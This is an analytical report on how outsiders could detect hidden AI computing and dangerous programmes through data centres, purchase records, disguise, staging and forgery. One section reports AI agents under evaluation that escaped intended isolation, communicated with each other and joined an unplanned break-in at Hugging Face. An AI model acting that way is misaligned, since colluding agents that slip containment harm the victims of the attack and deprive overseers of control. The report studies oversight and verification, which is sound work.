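1. Find a candidate. Most come from company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and a few turn up by accident. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, the researchers came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

2. Find the exact place. The researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of the area, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

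3. Estimate the power from the cooling equipment. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so a building's cooling capacity limits how many it can run. At a Google building in Omaha the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit works out at about 212 megawatts.

4. Convert the power into chips. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt and the rest of the computing equipment adds 74%, 100 megawatts can run about 57,000 chips (100,000 ÷ 1.74).

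The Omaha match is unusually close. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin. Amazon's standard data centres are harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

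The database's coverage has grown quickly. When Epoch AI launched it in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% comes from that period. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September 2026, across 86 sites, and by 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites missing in 2025 were probably left out because Epoch AI hadn't got to them yet or they were still unfinished, not because they were secret.

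Even so, between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing power is in places that the database does not include. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and warns that many more are below 100 megawatts. A site just under that size could hold nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in about three hours.

Permit records are also easier to obtain in some places than in others. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that American state and local laws vary, so some construction documents never become public. Elon Musk's xAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi to start powering its second Memphis data centre, possibly because approval was faster there. A search of Tennessee's permits alone would have missed them.

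Outside the United States, researchers often have no permits to consult. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate relies on satellite images, the cooling model, company disclosures and information about Huawei's chips. Because Huawei runs the site openly and the estimate depends partly on company disclosures, the case does not show that the same method would find a Chinese site whose owner kept it secret.

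### Checking the paperwork from above

Company announcements and permits can both be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares them with images of two sites. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, and a satellite image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steelwork still looked incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", though it also postponed the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

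The permits for xAI's first Memphis data centre allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35. An analyst who estimated on-site generating capacity from the permits would have missed more than half of the turbines. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

Both sites were already well known, which limits what the study proves. It concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because a large hall can look like any other industrial building. Small data centres may occupy part of an existing office or factory. The study's author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method.

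Satellite images reveal little about a building once it is finished. Parked cars show that staff are probably there, but the roof hides the chips, so they can't be counted. Thermal images might show whether a data hall is working or empty, since a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can pick out warm features about 3.5 metres across. They would not show whether the hall is training a model for cyberattacks or answering customers' questions, because both activities give off heat.

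### Who is using the chips

Finding a data centre and estimating its power does not show who is using its chips. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner at Abilene, for example, but OpenAI uses the chips there. Outsiders know this largely because the companies publicised it. According to Epoch AI, rental deals are often secret, and a tenant may use only part of a site.

Renting can also be cheap. By the formula given earlier, 10²⁴ operations take about 278,000 H100-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $560,000, roughly the price of buying sixteen H100-equivalents. The cost is the same whether the customer rents 100 chips for four months or 10,000 for a little over a day. The customer does not apply for a permit, and the only record may be an invoice.

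Governments have the same difficulty unless they require cloud companies to identify their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such "know your customer" rules, the US government cannot know how China is using its computing power. Even under such rules, a cloud company might not know what its customer was training.

A company can also reassign chips it already has. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents from serving customers to a secret project at the end of 2025, those 170,000 could have performed 10²⁴ operations in about 100 minutes. Outsiders would have seen no new purchase or building, and little change in the electricity supply.

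*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on an internet forum, applies this point to a company whose AI systems have begun to speed up AI research dramatically. Most of the construction would happen before that stage, and a data centre running research agents looks like one running chatbots. An outsider might notice that the company had far more computing power than its public products needed, but would have to know how many people used the products and how much computing each answer took. The company could reduce the computing per answer by serving smaller models.

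The essay is explicitly speculative and takes several objections seriously. Companies raise money by showing investors growing sales, they may need customers to improve their models, and hundreds of employees could leak the secret. These are good reasons to expect a secret project of this kind to come to light, but the evidence would come from investors, customers or staff, and building permits would be no more informative.

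### Two tests from 2026

We can use two recent events to ask whether purchase or hiring records could have warned outsiders of a dangerous capability. In July 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal one. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

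An outsider could have learned from OpenAI's purchases that it had an enormous amount of computing power, but those purchases would have looked much the same if its models had been bad at hacking. The agents ran in an evaluation, and a company with OpenAI's resources would probably not have needed to buy anything special to run it.

The best clue among hiring records is OpenAI's advertisement for a Head of Preparedness, which appeared seven months earlier and mentioned cyberattacks. It showed that OpenAI expected this kind of danger from its models. But the job was in safety, the advertisement did not indicate when the danger would arrive, and a careful company with much weaker models might have placed it too. A published paper describing the test that the agents were taking was at least as informative, because it showed that researchers considered models good enough at breaking into software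 for the skill to be worth measuring.

OpenAI did not plan the Hugging Face hack, so no record could have revealed a plan. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware of what its agents were doing. People who search for dangerous programmes assume that someone organises an effort and buys what it needs. In this case, OpenAI was already developing the general-purpose models that had the capability, and they caused harm when a test went wrong.

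The cryptography findings of autumn 2026 are a similar case. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the US government. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

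Chip orders would again have been uninformative, since nothing in the statement suggests that either company built a separate cluster for codebreaking. An advertisement for cryptographers would not have helped much either, because banks, cloud companies and phone makers all employ them. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Without those dates, outsiders cannot properly check what was visible in the records beforehand.

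Anthropic itself had issued a public warning. Its post *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described how researchers had used an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Those attacks did not affect any system in use, but anyone who read the post could have guessed that a better model might find something more serious. OpenAI made a comparable disclosure about hacking after the July break-in. It said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

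Purchase records and permits could have put OpenAI and Anthropic on a short list of companies with enough computing power to build such models. Such a list would be more useful for finding secretive companies, but these two were already famous, and the other large developers would have been on it too. The companies' own publications were far more specific, but an organisation that wanted to hide a capability would not publish such details.

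Two events are a small sample, and in both, the developers were testing models they intended to study or sell. A military unit that set out to build an AI system for cyberattacks might well leave a clearer trail, as happened with the Anhui tender.

### What a small site looks like

OpenAI and Anthropic operate at a scale too large to overlook. For much smaller projects, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated in July 2026 how much less noticeable the physical signs of a data centre are at smaller sizes. The table combines their descriptions with the time each site would need to perform 10²⁴ operations.

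| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment visible outside | What it could be mistaken for | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Almost any commercial building | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of its size | 28 hours |
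| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same, on a much larger scale | Another large data centre | 3 hours |

They judge that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable unless deliberately concealed. They cannot rule out concealed sites even between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

The evidence for the 10,000 mark is partly architectural. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of tall cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. But in a country with a million small commercial buildings, 3% would still be 30,000 buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten sensibly treat satellite images as a first filter before other methods.

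Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike an office, a data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. US government energy statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, averaging 75 megawatts of capacity. A 0.1-megawatt data centre is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers, and an owner who generates power on site may not appear in a utility's records.

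The 10-megawatt limit also depends heavily on Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which missed all four of the smaller sites in its sample, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four sites is also a small sample. A classifier that could find 40% of small sites would still miss four in a row about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

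A limit in megawatts allows more computing power with some chips than with others. Epoch AI's figures imply that ten megawatts of computing equipment would run about 11,800 H100-equivalents at xAI's second Memphis site, but only about 4,800 at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. A project that has to use Huawei's chips therefore needs more than twice as much electricity for the same computing power, which makes it easier to detect, at least until those chips improve.

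Smaller purchases also leave fewer records. Ten thousand H100s cost about $310 million, a sum that is hard to spend without bankers and suppliers noticing. A hundred cost $3.1 million, and eight about $250,000. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster in the world of about eight H100-equivalents.

### How much computing AI research needs

Eight chips would have been enough to develop about half of the advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, according to the study that Scher cites, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). The study covers 36 advances. For each one, Barnett used the original research paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the researchers' hardware was.

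Some of the most important advances in AI needed very little computing. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. Their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight older chips. One H100 could do the same work in about 11 hours. Other advances took few operations but a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for training models across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s, because a method for coordinating many chips can only be tested on many chips.

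The amount of hardware typically used for an advance roughly doubles each year, and Barnett projects a median of about 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is 125 times as many chips as in the eight-chip server, but they would still need only a 1-megawatt site, which looks like a hotel from outside.

The researchers probably used more computing than Barnett counted, because the papers describe successful experiments and include little about earlier failures. But they had plenty of chips and little reason to economise, so they may have used more than they needed. Barnett's catalogue also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything that developers do to a model after its main training run.

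A more basic objection is that a group can invent a method without knowing whether it works. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint at full size. Conversely, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most valuable advances help large training runs far more than small ones. These advances may look modest in a small experiment, so a team with eight chips might discard an idea that would have greatly improved a large model. If this is right, a secret group that wants to overtake the leading developers will sooner or later need a large cluster, which is much easier to find.

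*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were building ever larger clusters and looking for methods to suit them. Researchers with only a few chips might look for different methods and find them. Barnett makes a similar suggestion. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it by keeping a first-rate team on a small cluster for several years.

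The objection also applies only to groups trying to build a better model than anyone else has. A group that wants to adapt a published model for cyberattacks can rely on the large-scale testing done by the company that trained it, and so can a group willing to reach today's level of capability a few years late. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years. Satellites can usually find a site of the larger size, but usually can't find one of the smaller size.

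Small projects may not benefit so quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that developers working at small scale have seen much slower gains, closer to the rate at which hardware improves. Barnett estimates that computing performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If small projects' needs fell only that fast, the same reduction would take more than eight years.

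## Hidden, disguised and false records

A small site can escape notice without anyone trying to hide it, but some gaps and errors in the records are deliberate. Withholding means keeping a true record from outsiders, and disguise means misdescribing the goods or the buyer in the record of a real purchase. Both cause analysts to miss programmes. Staging means arranging physical objects so that an inspector will confirm a false record, which leads analysts to clear guilty organisations. A planted falsehood is a record of a deal that never took place, and it leads analysts to suspect innocent organisations.

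### Withholding: classified contracts and closed databases

The simplest way to keep a purchase out of public records is to classify it. In China, the same company may handle both open and secret purchases. Global Times (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, relayed a military announcement about one such company, the China Far East International Tendering Company. Investigators found that it had improperly forwarded many procurement notices by email and a messaging app, and had kept many classified documents on ordinary computers. Public notices do not show how much secret business such companies handle.

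China has also restricted foreign access to databases. According to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), new rules on exporting data took effect in September 2022, and several databases closed to foreigners over the following months. *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024) describes a longer decline in openness. The State Council, China's cabinet, published 88% of its policy documents in 2015 but only 68% in 2022.

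| Source | What readers lost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Science ministry's grant lists | The value of grants for national key projects, and who initiated the projects | After 2019 |
| Wind, a financial data service | Company registrations, shareholders and ultimate owners | 2022 to early 2023 |
| Qichacha, a company database | Access without a Chinese phone number | April 2023 |
| Tianyancha, a company database | Access from outside mainland China | By July 2023 |
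| CNKI, an academic database | Theses, conference papers, census data and statistical yearbooks | April 2023 |

investingLive's *Access to China economic & financial databases at Wind Information* (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds patents and procurement documents to the list of restricted material.

The loss of ownership records matters most for tracing purchases. A contract award names the supplier but not its owner, which an analyst has to find in a company register. Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reports that Wind's foreign customers could no longer see a company's shareholding structure or ultimate controller. Without that information, an analyst can't tell whether five resellers are separate businesses or belong to the same owner. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023)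 points out that American exporters have the same difficulty, because they need ownership and procurement data to comply with US trade restrictions.

The closures slowed research and made it more dependent on commercial data companies, but did not end it. CSET still collected thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, and C4ADS collected university contracts up to January 2026, using WireScreen for some of the ownership data.

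Many records are also unavailable for mundane reasons. Brussee and von Carnap tested 517 Chinese government websites from abroad and could reach only 74% on average. About 3% of the sites deliberately blocked foreign users, which explains roughly one failure in nine. Most of the other failures came from broken servers or network problems, so a page that won't load is poor evidence that somebody is hiding it.

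American records have become harder to use too. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training" with the military command that conducts American cyberattacks. Agencies do not have to report this type of agreement on USAspending.gov. In February 2026, the main public source for such agreements began redirecting visitors to a system that requires an account. Hardly anyone noticed the contract, although it was worth more than the $2 million that the Department of Defense initially committed to OpenAI's much better-known agreement.

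### Disguise: bundled chips and front companies

A buyer can publish a purchase and still make it hard to recognise. C4ADS found that Chinese institutions often included restricted Nvidia chips in large orders covering many products and suppliers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, awarded a contract for a "refined communications management platform" that included four A100s. A search of contract titles for AI terms would have missed it. C4ADS reports that the supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor as of June 2026.

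C4ADS describes the chips in these orders as "hidden", but bundling is weak evidence that a buyer meant to hide anything. Universities and hospitals often buy a whole system from one supplier so that one company is responsible for making it work. Using an unauthorised reseller is more suspicious, though a Chinese buyer with a harmless use for a restricted chip would probably have needed one too.

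Costello found American chips inside servers that military buyers described as "domestic". This kind of disguise can fail because buyers still have to say what the equipment must do. For example, some tenders for "domestic" chips gave the H200's exact specifications. WireScreen argues that the buyers' adaptations are valuable intelligence. These adaptations show that buyers know which products are restricted, but not what they want the products for.

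Front companies disguise the buyer instead of the goods. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors say two men used a fake property company in Tampa to send 400 A100 AI chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. A property company has little use for that many AI chips, so a record that named both the company and the chips would look odd, but it would not if it described the chips as "computer parts".

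In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice accuses three people of using the names of companies in Thailand as the supposed buyers of servers meant for China. According to Gerut, one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, of which 600 allegedly contained chips that needed an export licence. A company's compliance checks stopped that order and a later one for 500. An analyst who found the first purchase order would have had a genuine document that named a false buyer for servers that were never delivered. Much of the evidence comes from the defendants' private messages, in which one allegedly told another not to mention China.

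### Staging: the Supermicro servers

The best-documented allegation of staging concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment.

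1. A company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The defendants and its executives prepared false documents to show that Company-1 would use the servers itself.

2. A logistics company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million of them went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

3. When the manufacturer audited Company-1 in August 2025, the auditors were supposed to find the servers in storage. The defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of dummies, which were physical replicas that did not work.

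4. Sun and a broker later relabelled some of the dummies for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras filmed them.

That inspection took place in December 2025, and Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

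Supermicro's compliance staff had suspicions, although a lawyer quoted by Fortune (2026) said that they had apparently not detected the arrangement, which the lawyer called a "Potemkin warehouse". *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) explains that the staff held up shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

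Staging is a particular danger for chip accounting, because each dummy chip that inspectors accept as real reduces the apparent number of missing chips. Suppose a company imports 10,000 chips, installs 4,000 and smuggles out 6,000. If inspectors accept dummy servers as holding the other 6,000, they will find no chips missing.

Dummy servers can pass a count but cannot do any computing. If Company-1 had spent the whole $2.5 billion on H100s at about $31,000 each, it would have had about 80,000 of them, which would need roughly 80 megawatts. The real number would differ, since servers contain other equipment and some held newer chips. An electricity company could have confirmed whether Company-1 had a connection close to that size. Servers in storage need no power, so this check would not have immediately disproved the claim that the servers were in storage, but that claim would have become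 harder to believe if Company-1 kept buying servers with nowhere to run them.

### Planted falsehoods: one-dollar contracts and Niger's uranium

American contract databases have contained deals that never happened. The cybersecurity researcher Ronald Lovelace inserted two fake subawards (subcontracts or similar payments) to OpenAI, worth one dollar each, to demonstrate a security flaw. Lovelace told Poulson that he could have entered any amount, and that he had reported the problem to a government inspector general in mid-2025. Both entries were still public when Poulson wrote about them in March 2026.

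Poulson had found a much larger false entry several years earlier. It recorded a $1 billion subaward from the software company Palantir to itself, and its description named a homeless shelter and the person who supplied the data. Poulson called that person, a former government contracting officer, who confirmed it. The entry later disappeared from the database.

The two cases came to light through a confession and an absurd description. A false entry for a believable amount, between two companies that really do business, would offer neither clue. Adding up Palantir's subawards without reading them would have produced a total that was wrong by a billion dollars. The one-dollar entries would barely affect a total, but they would matter more in a count of the agencies or contractors that work with OpenAI.

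The most consequential forgeries were documents suggesting that Niger had planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. A foreign government gave them to the United States before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 28 January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The following month, the United States gave the documents to the IAEA. *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a declassified CIA note, records that the United States expressed doubts about the documents when it handed them over.

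The IAEA compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, according to VOA. CNN (2003) reported some of the mistakes. One letter had a "childlike" signature that was clearly not the president's. Another, dated October 2000, was on the paper of a 1980s military government and carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office 14 years earlier.

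On 7 March the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) reports that independent experts had also examined them. Four days after ElBaradei's statement, the CIA accepted the finding in its note. The documents were exposed quickly, but too late to change much, because the invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke.

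The Niger letters had signatures, dates and official titles that the IAEA could check. A database entry may have only names, an amount and a short description, so an outsider has less to check. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper written for an IAEA symposium, warns that deliberate falsehoods could also compromise the analysis of scientific literature and other public sources.

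### Why armies publish revealing tenders

China classifies some purchases and restricts foreign access to others, yet its army openly asked for deepfakes and tools for cyberattacks. One explanation is that a large bureaucracy cannot buy efficiently without open bidding. The PLA launched a public website for weapons procurement in January 2015. According to Defense Mirror's *China Unveils Military Weapon Procurement Website* (2015), the official aims were to bring military and civilian industry closer together and remove barriers to procurement. Probasco and colleagues add that China's big state defence companies have struggled to develop the AI technology the PLA wants, so it has turned to commercial companies.

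Publication also helps superiors watch their subordinates. An officer who can award a contract in secret can more easily give it to a friend, and Brussee and von Carnap list fighting corruption among the main reasons China publishes government information. An office that needs a supplier may see little risk in foreigners reading its tender, even if an intelligence service worries about it.

The sceptical view is that an army publishes only what it doesn't mind foreigners seeing. The requests that CSET collected had small budgets, which is consistent with this. Brussee and von Carnap warn that many of the Chinese sources still open will be there because they serve the authorities' political interests. A stronger version of the sceptical view is that some tenders are decoys, meant to exaggerate the PLA's abilities or mislead foreign analysts.

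Evidence of several kinds could help to distinguish these explanations.

| Evidence | If open bidding is simply necessary | If only unimportant purchases are public | If many tenders are decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' accounts | Show income from the contracts | Show income from the contracts | Show little or none |
| Later purchases | Maintenance, training and repeat orders | The same, but for minor systems | None |
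| Leaked secret contracts | Cover much the same kinds of work | Cover far more advanced work | Contradict the tenders |
| Officials' reaction to foreign reports | Remove or restrict the tenders | Mostly ignore the reports | Leave the tenders online |

The available evidence counts against the decoy theory. SecurityWeek describes research on Chinese cybersecurity companies that broke the PLA's procurement rules. The researchers link the rise in enforcement to new rules on competitive bidding in 2024, and suggest that commercial pressure contributed to the violations. Companies would be unlikely to risk penalties to win fake contracts, and the PLA would gain little from policing bids for them. The requests for banned American chips are also awkward for China, because they give Washington an argument for stricter controls.

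The disappearance of CSET's requests from the internet is weak evidence that they were genuine. Nobody has much reason to remove a decoy, but links often break for other reasons. Brussee and von Carnap tested links to Chinese policy documents about two years after publication and found that 22% no longer worked. A working website had dropped the document in only 2% of cases, and some of those removals may have been routine.

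It is harder to tell whether the PLA publishes tenders because it has to or publishes only the unimportant ones, since we would see real contracts with real suppliers in either case. Leaked classified contracts would be the best test. Until some appear, the most likely answer is that the tenders are mostly genuine and that the PLA buys its most sensitive systems elsewhere. But a purchase that an army considers minor can still be dangerous. A practice network for AI cyberattacks costs far less than a warship and might never be kept as secret.

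### How deception weakens a likelihood ratio

The earlier worked example assumed that 80% of dangerous programmes and 10% of innocent institutions leave a chip tender, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If half of the dangerous programmes that would have left a tender suppress it, the share with a visible tender falls to 40% and the ratio to 4. If someone also plants false tenders in the names of another 10% of innocent institutions, the ratio falls to 2.

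| Situation | Programmes with a tender | Innocent institutions with a tender | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged institution is a true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 80% | 10% | 8 | 3.9% |
| Half of the tenders suppressed | 40% | 10% | 4 | 2.0% |
| Half suppressed, with false tenders added | 40% | 20% | 2 | 1.0% |
| Seven in eight suppressed | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.5% |

The last column uses the same base rate of 5 programmes in 1,000 institutions. In the last row, finding a tender no longer helps identify a programme, although the programmes' real purchases have not changed. If programmes suppressed even more tenders, finding one would be slight evidence that an institution had no programme.

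Suppression also makes a missing tender less reassuring. At the original rates, 20% of programmes leave no tender, and finding none would lower a 10% suspicion to 2.4%. If half of the programmes' tenders are suppressed, 60% of programmes leave none, and the suspicion falls only to 6.9%.

Analysts rarely know what share of records is suppressed. They can test a conclusion by repeating the calculation with several suppression rates and seeing whether the decision changes. A case for inspection is weak if it depends on programmes hiding fewer than one tender in ten.

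### Signals that are costly to fake

Some signals are harder to fake than others. A tender or job advertisement takes almost no money or effort to write, whereas an 80-megawatt power connection requires equipment, money and the cooperation of an electricity company. A working AI model is even harder to fake, because outsiders can test it. Repeated payments to a supplier with real staff fall between these extremes.

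The cost of deception has to be high relative to what the deceiver stands to gain. If 5,000 dummy servers cost $1,000 each to make, the $5 million total would be only 0.2% of the $2.5 billion of sales in the Supermicro indictment. A government could afford much more elaborate deceptions than a smuggler.

A signal that is hard to fake may still be easy to hide. A working model for cyberattacks is hard to fake, but its owner can hide it by keeping it on a private server and never letting outsiders test it. Large power connections are useful signals because they are fairly hard to fake or hide.

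Comparing records from independent parties makes deception harder, because the deceiver has to corrupt or fool each of them. Suppose a company hiding a dangerous programme can get any one outside party to confirm its false story 30% of the time, while an honest company gets its true story confirmed 90% of the time. If the initial chance that a company is hiding such a programme is 10%, one confirmation lowers it to 3.6%. Three independent confirmations lower it to 0.4%, because the deceptive company would get all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), compared with 73% for the honest company (0.9³).

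If the same accomplice supplied all three confirmations, the suspicion should stay near 3.6%. In the Supermicro case, the alleged conspirators controlled or influenced the purchase orders, the leases and the contents of the warehouse, though these may have looked like separate evidence. It would have been better to ask the landlord about the leases and the electricity company about the power supply. The IAEA did something similar when it obtained Niger's own correspondence instead of comparing the suspect letters with one another.

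Whether two sources are independent depends on their motives as well as their organisations. A seller and a buyer are separate companies, but both profit if a smuggled server reaches China. A losing bidder or a tax office has less reason to support the buyer's account, although it may know less about the deal.

### The cost of exposure

Publishing a discovery can lead a government to close the source it came from. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that China's restrictions on foreign access to databases had begun in earnest after reports based on public information alarmed senior officials. Schneider and Zhang (2023), who quote the article, say that these reports included research by Washington think tanks on how the PLA acquires semiconductors. CSET, one of the organisations named, confirmed that it was notified in March of changes to its CNKI access and said it would continue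 its work.

The think tanks' reports may have sped up a change that was already under way, but they were probably not the only cause. The data-export rules had taken effect months earlier, and people familiar with Wind's restrictions blamed regulatory requirements, according to Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023). Brussee and von Carnap also mention concerns about personal information.

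Researchers disagree about how much to hold back. Mark Witzke of the research firm Rhodium Group told The China Project that someone will eventually use any open data, so researchers should not refrain from publishing. His argument is good for a famous database but weaker for an obscure clue that only a few people know how to read. Losing access to data can also affect people who had nothing to do with the research. CSET's Tessa Baker warned that analysts without good data may exaggerate China's technical abilities, and CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argues that the restrictions make both China and the United States less safe. Both organisations depend on such data, but their concern is reasonable, as the misreading of Iraq's aluminium tubes showed.

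People in China may face more serious consequences than a lost subscription. The political scientist Victor Shih says the revised anti-espionage law is so vague that using public information might violate it. The China Project notes that researchers with relatives or friends in China are especially vulnerable.

Some researchers already limit what they reveal. Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual PLA requests, partly because the documents are sensitive, and invited readers to contact them about sources. C4ADS makes some of its documents available only on request. This protects sources but makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Researchers can reduce this problem by saving copies before publication and letting an independent reviewer read the originals. The published version can still omit the source that would be easiest to close.

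## How export controls and AI agreements could use these records

A government that finds a suspicious purchase can use the record to decide where to look next, refuse an export licence, check what another state has declared, or accuse that state of running a dangerous programme. Each use needs its own standard of evidence, because looking in the wrong place wastes an analyst's time, whereas a false accusation can start a conflict.

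### Four uses and the evidence they need

Choosing which institutions to investigate requires the least evidence of any use of these records. In the earlier worked example, an institution that issued a chip tender had a 3.9% chance of running a dangerous programme. An analyst would have to check about 26 such institutions, on average, to find one true case. If each check took two days, that would be ten weeks' work, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a weapons programme.

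Refusing a licence takes more evidence, but officials don't have to prove that anyone has broken a rule, because the exporter is asking for permission. A wrong refusal means that a company loses a sale and a laboratory might not get its new server. An award notice that ties the customer to a military unit could reasonably be enough to refuse.

An inspector can check a declaration by comparing the declared number with the recorded one, without guessing at anyone's purpose. The difference has to be larger than the likely error in the data. Suppose a state declares that it imported 20,000 AI chips, while customs records accurate to within 10% show 30,000. The state has then imported at least 27,000 chips and has at least 7,000 to explain. If it had declared 28,000, the inspector would have no good reason to question the figure, because the records could be off by that much.

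Accusing a state requires the strongest evidence, because it has to convince other governments to reject every innocent explanation the accused government offers. Purchase records can't meet that standard alone, as Iraq's aluminium tubes showed. Their advantage over secret intelligence is that a government can show them to everybody without exposing a spy.

An agreement could also make a violation easier to prove. Baker and colleagues point out that it could define a state's refusal to cooperate with a check as a violation. Inspectors would then only need to show that they had asked a justified question and received no answer. A gap in customs data could justify the question even if it fell far short of proving that a secret programme existed.

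| Record | Where to look | Refusing a licence | Checking a declaration | Accusing a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tender | Yes | Yes, if it names a military buyer or use | No, it shows only a wish | No |
| Award notice | Yes | Yes | Partly, since inspectors can ask the supplier for delivery papers | As support |
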